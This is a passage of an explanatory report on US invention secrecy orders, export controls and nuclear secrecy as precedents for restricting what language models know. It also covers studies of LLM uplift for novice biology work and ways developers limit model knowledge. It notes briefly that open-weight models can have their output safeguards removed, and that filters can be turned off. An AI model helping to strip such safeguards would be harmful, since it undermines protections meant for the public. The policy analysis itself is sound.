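# Patent secrecy orders and export-controlled technical data as precedents for restricting what AI models know

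## What it means to restrict technical knowledge, in law and in an AI model

For more than eighty years, the United States has tried to restrict who can learn certain technical information, including information that private citizens discovered on their own. The patent office orders inventors to keep certain inventions secret. Export rules can require a licence before an engineer explains a design to a foreign colleague. Nuclear law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret no matter who works it out. Companies that build large language models now face a related task. These programs answer questions in ordinary language after learning from enormous quantities of text, which can include papers on viruses, explosives and software flaws. Developers and governments have begun to restrict what the models learn, what they output and who may use them. In June 2026, the US government applied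 export rules to two models from the company Anthropic.

In both settings, the information is seldom wholly secret by the time anyone tries to restrict it. Parts of it may be in journals or old reports, or known to people who have changed jobs. So it matters how public the information already is, and how much work a reader would still have to do to use it.

### Degrees between secret and common knowledge

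The history of the TEA laser shows how much the availability of technical knowledge can vary. *The TEA Set*, a sociological study by Collins (1974), traces how British laboratories learned to build this gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory first operated in early 1968. The design was secret for two years, so only a few people knew how to build it. In 1970 it became public but remained obscure. Most of the British scientists first heard of it from a small note in *New Scientist*, and the first journal article, five months later, gave too little detail for anyone to build the laser. The knowledge was then scattered across conference talks, internal reports and a growing number of papers. A later article collected it in one place, with scale drawings, coordinates, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. Two Canadian firms also sold the finished device, and their buyers needed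 almost none of this knowledge.

The last step is even shorter with software, because a computer file can carry out a procedure for someone who could not have written it. Information at the obscure and scattered stages is semi-public knowledge, meaning that someone has disclosed it somewhere but it is hard to find or use.

Assembly is real work even when every fact is in print. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, ran a test of this that Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. Livermore gave three young physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, access to unclassified material only, and asked for a credible bomb design. They produced one. Nobody handed them a secret. Their contribution was to select and check: which of thousands of public facts mattered, which were wrong, what was missing and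 how to calculate it. Anyone who does that work once and publishes the result saves the next person the labour, though no single fact in it is new. A language model that has read the scattered sources can do some of the same work on request. (The three were trained physicists, though, and what they produced was a design on paper.)

### Tacit knowledge

Some know-how is never written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People learn it by practice and by working beside someone who has it.

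Collins found that nobody he had spoken to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited a working laser, telephoned its builders or taken on someone from the team. The builders often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a recipient found impossible to manage. An American laboratory built a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

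Tacit knowledge also matters in nuclear weapons design. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, reports that Livermore's first designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, where the first bombs were designed, but their first two devices fizzled. They were also trying new materials and designs, so inexperience was not the only cause. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably will not stop a weapons programme but will make it slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, go further, arguing that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented.

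The barrier can also fall. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, which once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

Whether language models also lower the barrier is disputed. The best evidence so far is a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that mimic the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading language models. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models got further through the intermediate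 steps, and 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts and notebooks and traced many of the novices' failures to the wrong materials or methods, rather than to a lack of hands-on skill that no text could have supplied. One task began with choosing the right DNA fragments from a list, which is desk work. Of the 60 people in the model group who ordered materials, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly. In the new count, only 29 began their last attempt with both the right fragments and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The success rate of 12 in 29 probably overstates how well novices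 in general would do with the right materials and method, since people who got the desk work right may also have been more able at the bench. Even so, the new analysis attributes a good part of the failure to the models' advice, which is better in newer models.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object to the term "tacit knowledge" because it lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while learning to diagnose failures that no manual covers takes years. If a dangerous task needs only the easy skills, inexperience protects very little. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. So the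 value of keeping a text from someone depends on the task. The text may be most of what they lack if the remaining skill takes weeks to learn, but it is a small part if that skill takes years.

### Three legal tools

A secrecy order forbids disclosing an invention described in a patent application and stops the patent from being granted. The U.S. statute that authorizes these orders, *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, covers even inventions in which the government has no property interest, so an order can apply to a private person's privately funded work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page, 6,471 orders were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. They range from a ban on export alone to what amounts to full classification.

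Export rules apply to information as well as goods. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control technical data, meaning the information required to design, make, operate or repair military items. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control the technology behind civilian items with military uses and some less sensitive military items. Both sets of rules exempt most published information.

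Classification limits information to people whom the government has cleared to see it. It ordinarily covers the government's own secrets. The exception is Restricted Data, nuclear weapons information that the law treats as classified from the moment it exists, no matter who produced it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats nuclear secrecy as the closest precedent for classifying research on dangerous AI.

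### The limit on prior restraint

All three tools can impose a prior restraint, which is a government ban on speech before publication. American courts distrust prior restraints more than almost any other restriction on speech. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case, in which the government asked the courts to stop two newspapers from printing a classified history of American decision-making on Vietnam. The Court refused, holding in a short unsigned opinion that any prior restraint faces "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and that the government had not overcome it.

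The opinion does not define what would have been enough, so lawyers turn to the justices' separate opinions. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. Justice Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably and directly cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea, though he left open the possibility of suppressing information that could set off a nuclear holocaust. Mark and Scher treat Stewart's phrase as the Court's own test for any future ban on AI research, but it comes from a concurrence that two justices signed, so the standard is less settled than they suggest.

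Two justices also considered that the papers had already leaked. Justice Douglas noted that many sets were outside controlled custody and that the contents were all history, dating from 1968 or earlier. Justice White doubted that an injunction could still prevent the harm, but he also stressed that Congress had not authorised such a ban and that the newspapers might still be prosecuted after publication. The case is an uncertain guide for technical information because secrecy orders, export rules and Restricted Data all rest on statutes, and a working weapon design, unlike the papers, is not a historical record.

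Licensing raises a somewhat different question from an outright ban. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an AI model, provided it has clear standards, quick decisions and review by a judge, and the government must justify any refusal. They also argue that free-speech law probably protects the algorithms used in training, which engineers read and discuss, but not the trained model, which consists of numbers that only a machine can follow. The Supreme Court has not settled either point.

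### How a language model holds knowledge, and where developers can restrict it

Training starts with billions of numbers set more or less at random. A training program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. The resulting numbers, called the model weights, hold what the model knows and can do. Knowing some chemistry makes it easier to predict the next line of a chemistry paper, so the weights come to hold facts, procedures, and ways of reasoning from one fact to another. The model usually learns material well when many sources repeat it, but may retain nothing from material that appeared only once.

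A model stores each fact across many weights that also encode other facts, so a developer cannot simply delete it. Even when a fact is missing from the weights, the model may infer it from related facts it did learn. Many models can also get missing information by searching the web or reading a document that the user supplies.

A developer can intervene as early as the training data. Data filtering removes chosen material before training, so the model never learns it. After training, unlearning changes the model's weights so that the model no longer shows certain knowledge.

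Restrictions on outputs leave the knowledge in the model. Developers train the model to refuse some requests and add separate filters that block dangerous answers. The same model can therefore reveal more when the filters are off, as they were in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

The last option is to restrict access to the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and choose its customers, or a government can require a licence before certain people use the model. Releasing the weights openly removes this control, because anyone can then download them, run them, retrain them and remove the output safeguards.

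### Five questions for comparing the cases

Patent law, export control and machine learning share little vocabulary, but the same five questions apply to restrictions in all three.

1. Who is bound? A secrecy order binds the applicant, but it cannot stop a stranger abroad from making the same discovery. Filtering one company's training data does nothing to a competitor's model.
2. What object does the restriction cover? It may be an idea, a document, a file that runs on a machine, a set of weights or a conversation with a foreign colleague.
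3. At what moment does it apply? Restricted Data is secret from creation, a secrecy order follows a patent application, and an export rule applies when information crosses to a foreign recipient. Data filtering has to come before training, whereas a developer can add an output filter the day after release.
4. What happens once the information is public? The law may release it, as the export rules mostly do, or go on forbidding people to repeat it. For an open-weight model the practical question is whether anyone can call back the copies.
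5. How does the restriction end? In peacetime a secrecy order lapses after a year unless an agency affirms that the national interest still requires it, although a declared national emergency can keep it in force for longer. A gap in a model's training data has no expiry date, and closing it means more training.

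## How US patent secrecy orders work

To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it. The government then publishes the description. For a military invention, that description can reveal more than the product does. In 1950 a Navy patent lawyer told Congress about a copper-based paint that let warships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed. He testified that he could hand anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, but that a patent application for it "is a book which tells the complete story". *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) recounts his testimony as part of the House Committee on Government Operations' investigation into how agencies were using secrecy orders.

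Congress first allowed secrecy orders in 1917, and only in wartime. It dropped the wartime requirement in 1940, and in 1942 it extended the power for the rest of the Second World War. By 1951 a peace treaty with Japan was about to end that power, along with the orders still in force. The Invention Secrecy Act of that year made the power permanent. The Act's peacetime rules hardly mattered at first, because President Truman had declared a national emergency in December 1950, and under the Act every order lasted until six months after the emergency ended, which turned out to be March 1979.

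### From application to order

When an engineer with no government contracts applies for a patent on a radar-absorbing coating, staff at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screen the application for possible harm to national security, as they do every application. Their main guide is the Patent Security Category Review List, in which the defence agencies describe the technologies they want to see. According to the USPTO's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991), the screeners also use the export-control lists.

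The engineer cannot check whether her coating is on the category list, because the current edition is secret. The 1971 edition, which is public, includes chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators, inflatable boats and any weapons system with components that "would bring about a unique result or results". The government has also released a 2009 edition, with almost everything below the main headings blacked out. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), a law-review article about secrecy orders on private inventors, compares the 2009 edition with a British list from 2008 that was released almost in full. Nestor presumes that the two governments look for similar things, and doubts that the American list needs so much redaction.

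If the Patent Office thinks that disclosure "might" harm national security, it lets the defence agencies read the application, including the Defense Department, the Energy Department and others designated by the President, such as Homeland Security. Everyone who reads it signs a dated acknowledgement for the file. The agencies then decide whether disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", which is a stricter test. If any of them decides it would, the U.S. Code requires the Commissioner of Patents to issue a secrecy order. When the government has a property interest in the invention, disclosure need only be something that "might" harm national security, and the agency that holds the interest decides alone.

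So the agency makes the real decision. The House committee found that the Patent Office could do little more than try to talk an agency out of an order by showing that someone had already published the invention. The committee also criticised the legal test as subjective and looser than the one the executive branch then used to classify its own documents. The military services had delegated the decision far down their ranks.

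Robert Stoll, a former Commissioner of Patents, said in a court declaration that the programme involves only a few dozen of the patent office's roughly 10,000 employees, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership While Lawsuit Plays Out* (2025).

### Three types of order

The three types of secrecy order differ in how much they still allow the engineer to do. The Patent Office's manual for examiners describes them in its chapter *Secrecy Orders* (USPTO, 2022).

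A Type I order covers unclassified technology with military or space uses that export law already controls. It allows disclosure for "legitimate business purposes", including making and selling the product in the United States and exporting it under a licence. In practice the owner has to obey the export rules and wait for the patent.

A Type II order covers classified or classifiable information whose owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department. The owner already has procedures for handling secrets and treats the invention like any other classified material.

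Type III is the general order, used when the other two do not fit. The engineer gets one if her coating is sensitive enough to classify but she has no security agreement. It forbids her to tell anyone new about the invention without the Commissioner's written consent, although the Patent Office often attaches a permit that relaxes the ban. On its face, the strictest order goes to the inventor with the fewest ties to the defence establishment, since a contractor under a Type II order can still talk to other people with clearances.

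All three types cover the invention itself as well as the application. The engineer cannot publish the same material in a journal article, and the order also covers any other application that contains a significant part of it. In 1980 the Patent Office maintained that an order stays in force even if the inventor abandons the application.

Meanwhile, the examination continues. The Patent Office deletes the application from its image files and gives a printed copy to a designated examiner. It keeps its secrecy-order records in a locked vault and accepts petitions about the orders only on paper, according to the USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026). If the examiner finds the coating patentable, the office notifies the engineer and suspends the case. If the examiner issues a final rejection, the engineer must appeal to keep the application pending, though the office normally will not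 schedule a hearing until the order ends.

Wilfully disclosing an invention under a secrecy order can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The Commissioner can also declare the invention abandoned from the date of the violation, and the inventor then loses any claim against the government for compensation.

### The foreign-filing licence

The Act also requires anyone who makes an invention in the United States to get a licence before seeking a patent abroad during the first six months after filing at home. This gives the agencies time to read the application before a copy leaves the country. Every US application counts as a request for the licence, and if six months pass without a secrecy order, the inventor no longer needs one to file abroad. An inventor who files abroad too early can lose the right to a US patent.

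Far more people deal with this rule than with secrecy orders. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a paperwork notice, the USPTO estimated that each year it would receive 6,948 petitions for an expedited licence from people with no matching US application, and another 144 for a retroactive licence from people who had filed abroad by mistake.

### Renewal, petition and appeal

The agency that requested an order can renew it every year, indefinitely. In 1980 technical staff had to review about 3,500 orders a year for renewal, on top of some 4,000 new applications. The House committee worried that this workload would make orders either too hard or too easy to obtain.

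The engineer can petition the Patent Office to lift or change the order, or to let her disclose the invention to particular people. The office forwards the petition to the agency that asked for the order. If the agency refuses to lift the order, she has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The committee objected to this sequence because the Act grants the appeal without requiring a petition first. Congress had removed that requirement from the bill in 1951, but the Patent Office restored it by regulation.

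The applicant can also offer to cut the sensitive passages. The agency may agree to end the order if a skilled reader could still make the invention from what remains. This will often fail, because for many inventions the reader needs the sensitive part.

The USPTO expects only about five petitions a year to lift a secrecy order and about 20 for permission to disclose or a change in terms.

### How many orders there are

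The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* collects the yearly totals of secrecy orders that the Patent Office reports. John Doe orders are those on private inventors' inventions that the government neither funded nor owns.

| Fiscal year | In effect at year end | New orders | Orders lifted | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
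| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

In each of these years, the agencies lifted fewer than 1% of the orders in force. The statute's one-year limit therefore does little to end orders in practice, although many of the inventions may still be sensitive.

New orders nearly tripled in 2024, to 356. The Navy, the Air Force and the Defense Technology Security Administration, which handles export controls for the Pentagon, account for almost all of the increase. Of the 2024 orders, 145 were Type I, 103 Type II and 102 Type III, and agencies outside the Defense Department requested the other six. IPWatchdog's figure of about 50 orders a year out of 600,000 applications fits 2020 much better than 2024, but with that many applications, 356 orders would still be only about one in 1,700.

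Over the five years, 76 of 674 new orders, or 11%, were John Doe orders. The share has varied widely, and the Federation of American Scientists counted 21 of 139 in fiscal 2013 (2013) and 39 of 132 in fiscal 2017 (2017). The zero for 2024 is odd because agencies requested 102 Type III orders that year, and those exist largely for owners outside the security system. The Patent Office may have changed how it counts, so the zero is weak evidence that orders on private inventors have stopped.

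### Classified applications and atomic weapons

Most secret applications come from the government or its contractors, and some contain classified information from the start. The Patent Office accepts classified applications by hand delivery or by mail to its security unit. The applicant must then get a secrecy order from the responsible agency, have the application declassified, or show a good-faith effort to get an order. Otherwise the application lapses.

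Agencies file such applications because the filing date secures their claim to the invention, even if the patent can't be granted for decades. The Manhattan Project filed secret applications on its own work during World War II, partly to prevent anyone else from patenting it.

An agency can also ask the Commissioner to seal an application completely. In 1980 the Defense Department had two sealed applications, one of them British in origin, and not even examiners with security clearances could read them. The chairman of the board that handled the military's requests testified that the secrecy orders on sealed applications were renewed automatically, without review.

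A secrecy order can remain in force after the invention it covers has been declassified. In 1963 the Patent Office imposed one on radar-absorbing tiles that the Conductron Corporation made for the F-111 aircraft. The tiles themselves were classified because a laboratory could have worked out their properties from a sample. By 1970 Conductron had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap, and destroying the waste tiles at various sites would have cost the Air Force about $650,000. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, partly because others in the field had caught up. The secrecy order on the patent application remained until February 1975, although Conductron had told the Air Force that the material had commercial uses.

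Even after a secrecy order expires, the inventor must protect any classified information or nuclear Restricted Data in the application until the authorities say otherwise.

The Atomic Energy Act, whose patent sections appear in WIPO's *Legislative Implementation of Flexibilities*, bars any patent on an invention useful only in an atomic weapon. For inventions useful in producing atomic energy or bomb material, the inventor must either apply for a patent or report the invention to the Energy Department within 180 days. The department may read every patent application in this field, but it must still request a secrecy order to stop publication.

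### Agreements with allies

A US order alone could not keep an invention secret if the inventor's application became public in London or Tokyo. From the 1950s, the United States made agreements under which allied patent offices keep each other's sensitive inventions secret. The Federation of American Scientists lists agreements with Italy from 1952, Britain from 1953, Japan from 1956 and NATO from 1960. The manual now lists 18 countries.

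An inventor under a Type I order can file in the countries that the order names. Under other orders, she must first petition for permission, listing every country where she wants to file and every lawyer and agent who will handle the papers, with a statement vouching for their loyalty. The agency that requested the order arranges the filing. She cannot file directly with the European Patent Office, which has no secrecy agreement with the United States, so she has to file separately in each member country. The arrangement also covers inventions of foreign origin filed in the United States, which accounted for nine of the new American orders in fiscal 2024.

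Even in an allied country, the agreements do not bind a researcher who makes the same discovery and publishes it without seeking a patent.

### When the invention is already out

The regulations allow for the possibility that an order comes too late. A petition to lift an order may set out any facts that make it "ineffectual or futile". An inventor who relies on earlier publications or patents must give full details of them and should attach copies. In 1979 the director of the National Security Agency, defending a recent order on a cryptographic invention, said that if the inventor had published in an academic journal "there would have been no question of a secrecy order".

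Under US patent law, an inventor can make an invention public and then apply for a patent within one year without her own disclosure counting against her. Suppose the engineer describes her coating at a conference in March, applies for a patent in September and receives a Type III order in November.

1. In March there is no order, so the Invention Secrecy Act does not stop the talk. (The export rules might, which is a separate question.) The talk may cost her patents in countries such as China, where the grace period is much stricter.
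2. In September she is still within the year, so she can apply in the United States. The agencies now have until the following March before she may file abroad without a licence.
3. In November the order forbids her to tell anyone who did not already know of the invention. It also covers unpublished details, such as a mixing temperature that she left out of the talk.
4. She must now deal with her audience. She has to tell the US citizens who heard her in the United States about the order and the penalties. She must not mention the order to foreign listeners. Instead she reports their names and addresses to the Patent Office, with the date and what they learned.
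5. She can petition to have the order lifted, with her slides attached.

The fourth step can extend the ban to people who never applied for a patent. Under the penalty section of *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, in the U.S. Code, anyone who knows of the order and willfully discloses the invention is subject to punishment. An American who heard the talk and then receives the inventor's notice of the order could therefore commit a crime by repeating what he heard, while a listener in Beijing can build the coating and publish the results.

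The success of her petition should depend on how much she disclosed in the talk. If the conference put her slides online with the full recipe, keeping the application secret protects very little. If she showed only performance curves, a competitor would know that such a coating exists but not how to make it, much as readers of the first journal article on the TEA laser could not build one. The regulation sets no threshold between these cases, and the agency that wanted the order decides how much secrecy is left to protect.

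Nestor argues that a 2013 reform of patent law weakened the Act by widening the exceptions for disclosure before filing, especially for use and sale abroad. This argument is weaker than it looks because use or sale abroad did not count against a US patent before 2013, so the new exception mostly softens a restriction the reform itself introduced. Nestor argues more convincingly that the new rules encourage inventors to publish early, since an inventor who publishes first can stop someone else's later publication from blocking the patent. But Nestor gives no figures on how many inventors do so, and anyone who wants patents in countries with stricter rules still has good reason to keep an invention secret until filing.

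### Compensation

The Act gives an inventor the right to compensation for the damage an order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. She can apply to the agency that asked for the order from the time the Patent Office tells her it would grant the patent if not for the order until six years after the patent issues. If they cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay her up to 75% of what it considers fair, and she can sue for the rest. She can also wait until the patent issues and sue without applying to the agency first.

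The House committee called this right "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders the military's patent board requested. Ten claims were denied. Eight were settled, five of them only after the inventor sued. Most of the rest were pending in court or before the agencies.

Part of the difficulty is proving a loss. The defence agencies held that an inventor whose only possible customer was the government lost nothing if the government did not buy. The engineer can hardly show what other customers would have paid when the order forbids her to approach them.

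Large companies did better. In 1961 International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million for past use of a radar invention, plus licence fees of up to $300,000 a year. In 1977 General Electric settled another radar case for $400,000 and sold the government a licence for $875,000. These sums are a poor measure of compensation for secrecy, because both companies were claiming mainly for the government's use of their inventions. Army lawyers told the committee that damages for a secrecy order were often a small part of such settlements.

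Courts have allowed inventors to sue while a secrecy order is in force. Otto Halpern, a physicist, had invented a way to evade radar, and the government argued that his suit could not proceed until it lifted the order. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a federal appeals court rejected that argument and held that the case could be tried behind closed doors if the judge could do so without seriously risking military secrets. The government can still invoke the state secrets privilege if the evidence would reveal secrets the parties do not already know. The privilege lets it withhold evidence and sometimes ends the case.

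Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple, invented a way to defend aircraft against heat-seeking missiles. They sued the Air Force in May 2014 over the secrecy order on their patent application. The government settled for $63,000 in December 2015.

### Prior restraint and the missing court review

The Damnjanovics also argued that the order had violated their freedom of speech. The Air Force replied that it had already lifted the order, so the restriction was a past injury and a ruling could not help them. The court agreed and dismissed the claim without deciding it.

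Nestor builds on their case to argue more broadly that an order on a private inventor is a prior restraint on information that never belonged to the government. Since the government lost the Pentagon Papers case over its own classified documents, Nestor asks how a ban on a private person's idea could pass the same test. Yet inventors have almost no way to raise this question in court. Before an order is issued, they cannot prove that one is coming, partly because the list is secret. While it is in force, the government can invoke state secrets, and an inventor who reveals too much in a public filing risks prison. After it ends, the claim is moot. Nestor searched two legal databases and found only two relevant cases that raised the First Amendment, and one of those plaintiffs could never identify an order against him. The search would have missed cases under seal, but the result fits the committee's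 1980 finding that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified.

Nestor also relies on *Farag v. DTRA*, a 2007 case in which an inventor asked for a secrecy order on his own method of enriching uranium and sued when the agencies refused. The judge called the danger from someone reading the application "too remote and generalized" to give him the right to sue. Nestor takes this to cast doubt on secrecy orders in general, but the ruling was about whether the inventor had suffered an injury, not whether the government could have restricted his method.

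The case for the Act begins with the fact that patents are voluntary and public. An inventor who applies for one is asking the government to publish complete instructions that any foreign military can read. An agency can lift a mistaken secrecy order and compensate the inventor, but it cannot undo publication. Weapons also take years to develop, so a power limited to wartime would take effect after the useful documents had been published. Senator Patrick McCarran, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, told the Senate in 1951 that the temporary laws were about to lapse and that national security required a permanent one. Nestor accepts that some inventions are dangerous enough to justify a restraint and that the Act as a whole may be constitutional, even if particular orders are not.

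These are good reasons for the government to refuse to print a weapon design, but less convincing reasons to forbid the inventor from discussing it, especially when she could have published it freely the day before she filed. The argument that mistakes can be corrected also depends on inventors getting paid and on someone outside the agency checking its judgement, and the record on both is poor. Nestor proposes that the government publish a usable version of the category list, that courts improve their procedures for hearing classified cases, and that inventors keep the right to challenge an order after it ends. In 1980, the House committee had already urged Congress to settle the questions Congress postponed in 1951, beginning with why the country needs invention secrecy in peacetime. The wording of the section of the Act that authorises the orders has barely changed since 1952.

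## What secrecy orders did to inventors and to the spread of knowledge

When the House committee investigated secrecy orders in 1980, its evidence was mostly testimony and 29 compensation claims. Economists have since measured the orders' effects across thousands of patents. Outsiders cannot observe an invention while it is secret, so the two main studies rely on applications whose orders the government eventually lifted. One covers the Second World War, and the other covers patents filed between 1982 and 2000.

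### The wartime programme

Secrecy orders under the 1940 law had no expiry date, and inventors could not appeal them. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) describes how officials used the law. Patent examiners sent any application they thought bore on national defence to a special office, where staff from as many as four wartime agencies read it. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift one early, which took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave the order alone.

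Army records list 11,182 orders by mid-June 1945, and Gross puts the final total near 11,200, or about one for every 25 patents filed. The rate was much higher in some fields. Among patents filed from 1939 to 1945, secrecy orders covered 45% of those in cryptography, 38% in radar and 29% in synthetic resins and rubber. Much of this technology also had civilian uses. The overall wartime rate was roughly 200 times the rate from 2005 to 2015, when the Patent Office issued 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. According to the Federation of American Scientists, most modern orders cover inventions developed with government support, so wartime results for firms without a government customer apply to only a minority of modern orders.

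On 30 August 1945 the Commissioner of Patents announced that nearly all wartime secrecy orders would lapse on 30 November. The agencies used those three months to list exceptions, and fewer than 800 orders survived, mostly on nuclear inventions. Gross leaves the Manhattan Project's patents out of his analysis for this reason. The mass release is useful for research because its date did not depend on the merits of any one invention. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in the spring of 1945 stayed secret for a few months.

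### How Gross found the secret applications

Records from three wartime agencies identify 8,475 secret patent applications, about three quarters of the total. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran the government's wartime research contracts, kept about 24,000 review forms, each with an application's serial number and the reviewers' decision. A second agency kept index cards, and the Army's lawyers had lists of secret inventions that their owners had offered to the government. By 1979, 6,353 of the 8,475 applications had become patents. The rest had been abandoned by their owners or were still secret, including two cryptographic inventions that did not receive patents until 2000.

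The files also list applications that the agencies reviewed and decided not to restrict, of which 13,131 became patents. These make a good comparison group because an examiner had thought them sensitive enough to send for review, but their inventors remained free to publish. If the secret patents fared differently from these, the secrecy order is a more likely cause than the subject matter. Because a quarter of the orders are missing, some secret patents are counted as open, which would tend to understate the effects of secrecy rather than exaggerate them.

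### What happened to the firms

Gross studied firms and other patent owners that had patented before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order during the war. For each field of technology, he calculated the share of an owner's wartime filings that had become secret, then checked whether the owner filed any patent in that field after the war. The table shows the estimated change from the early 1930s, in percentage points, in the chance of filing at least one patent, for an owner whose wartime filings in the field were all secret compared with one that had almost no secret filings.

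| Patent owners | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27.0 | −30.4 | −24.5 |
| Without an OSRD research contract | −39.6 | −38.2 | −25.5 |
| With an OSRD research contract | +11.9 | +8.8 | +2.6 |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67.0 | −64.6 | −40.1 |

The figures for research contractors could easily be due to chance, but the others are too large for that. Some owners, especially small ones and those whose earlier patents were all in one area, stopped patenting in every field for a time. They had no other line of work to move into and no government customer for the invention they could not sell.

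A drop in patents is not necessarily a drop in inventing, since a firm that had lost one invention to a secrecy order might keep the next as a trade secret. Gross thinks that research itself fell, but his argument is indirect. Small firms reacted most, whereas a switch to trade secrets should have shown up mainly among large ones. The owners with the most secret filings were also probably doing the most military work, so their patenting might have fallen anyway when military demand collapsed in 1945. The effect is strongest among owners without a research contract, which counts against this explanation, though many of them could still have been supplying the armed forces.

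It is less clear why the effect lasted until 1960, long after the orders had ended. Gross suggests that firms found it expensive to return to a line of research they had left. The permanent Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 may also have kept them wary.

### Products that reached the market late

Selling some inventions, such as a new chemical, can disclose the secret. Gross tested whether secrecy orders delayed sales by searching the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer and the one with the most secrecy orders. He looked for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945. Forty-five of the terms came from secret patents. None of the 45 was in the 1944 catalogue, compared with 50 of the other 527. The 1946 catalogue listed one of the 45 and 59 of the others. By the 1955–56 edition the difference had nearly disappeared,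 with 13% of the terms from secret patents listed and 15% of the others.

This fits a delay of a few years, but the evidence is limited. At the general rate, only about four of the 45 terms would have appeared in 1944, and they come from one company's catalogue. Most of the pattern comes from terms in other companies' patents, which Du Pont may never have planned to use.

Complaints from the time support this. Vannevar Bush, who directed the OSRD, reported that its contractors feared foreign companies would reach the world market first. National Cash Register risked losing its patent rights in Britain unless it pursued an application there, which its American secrecy order forbade.

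### Inventions that were never built on

Secrecy can also harm people who never receive an order, because they cannot build on inventions they have not heard of. Economists usually look for this harm in patent citations, which are a patent's references to earlier patents on related technology. A simple count of citations would mislead here because the agencies had picked out important inventions, and the secret patents eventually received over one and a half times as many citations as the typical patent from the same field and year.

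Gross therefore compared the effects of long and short secrecy. He compared secret patents filed in each year of the war with open patents from the same field and year, then measured how the difference changed between 1940 and 1945. Among owners without an OSRD contract, later patents were about 13 percentage points more likely to cite a secret patent filed in 1945 than one filed in 1940. Most of the lost citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the original, and patents filed later than that show little difference. Gross concludes that the wartime orders prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that the original inventions were not permanently forgotten.

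He found no effect when all owners were grouped together. Research contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, which may be why their patents did not suffer. Where he did find an effect, it was on whether a patent received one or two citations, and he detected none on whether it received many. Because the Patent Office did not print citations on patents until February 1947, the data cannot show what other inventors did while the orders were in force.

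*Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) studies that period for more recent orders, using citations of earlier patents. Suppose an engineer patents an antenna in 1980, and in 1986 someone else applies for a patent on an improved version and receives a secrecy order. Nobody can cite the improvement while it is secret, but anyone can still cite the 1980 patent. If news of the improvement would have drawn more people into this line of work, secrecy should reduce citations of the 1980 patent. The researchers call such earlier patents antecedents, and built their comparison in three steps.

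1. They collected 2,121 patents with American owners, filed between 1982 and 2000, that had been under secrecy orders. The orders lasted 4.1 years on average.
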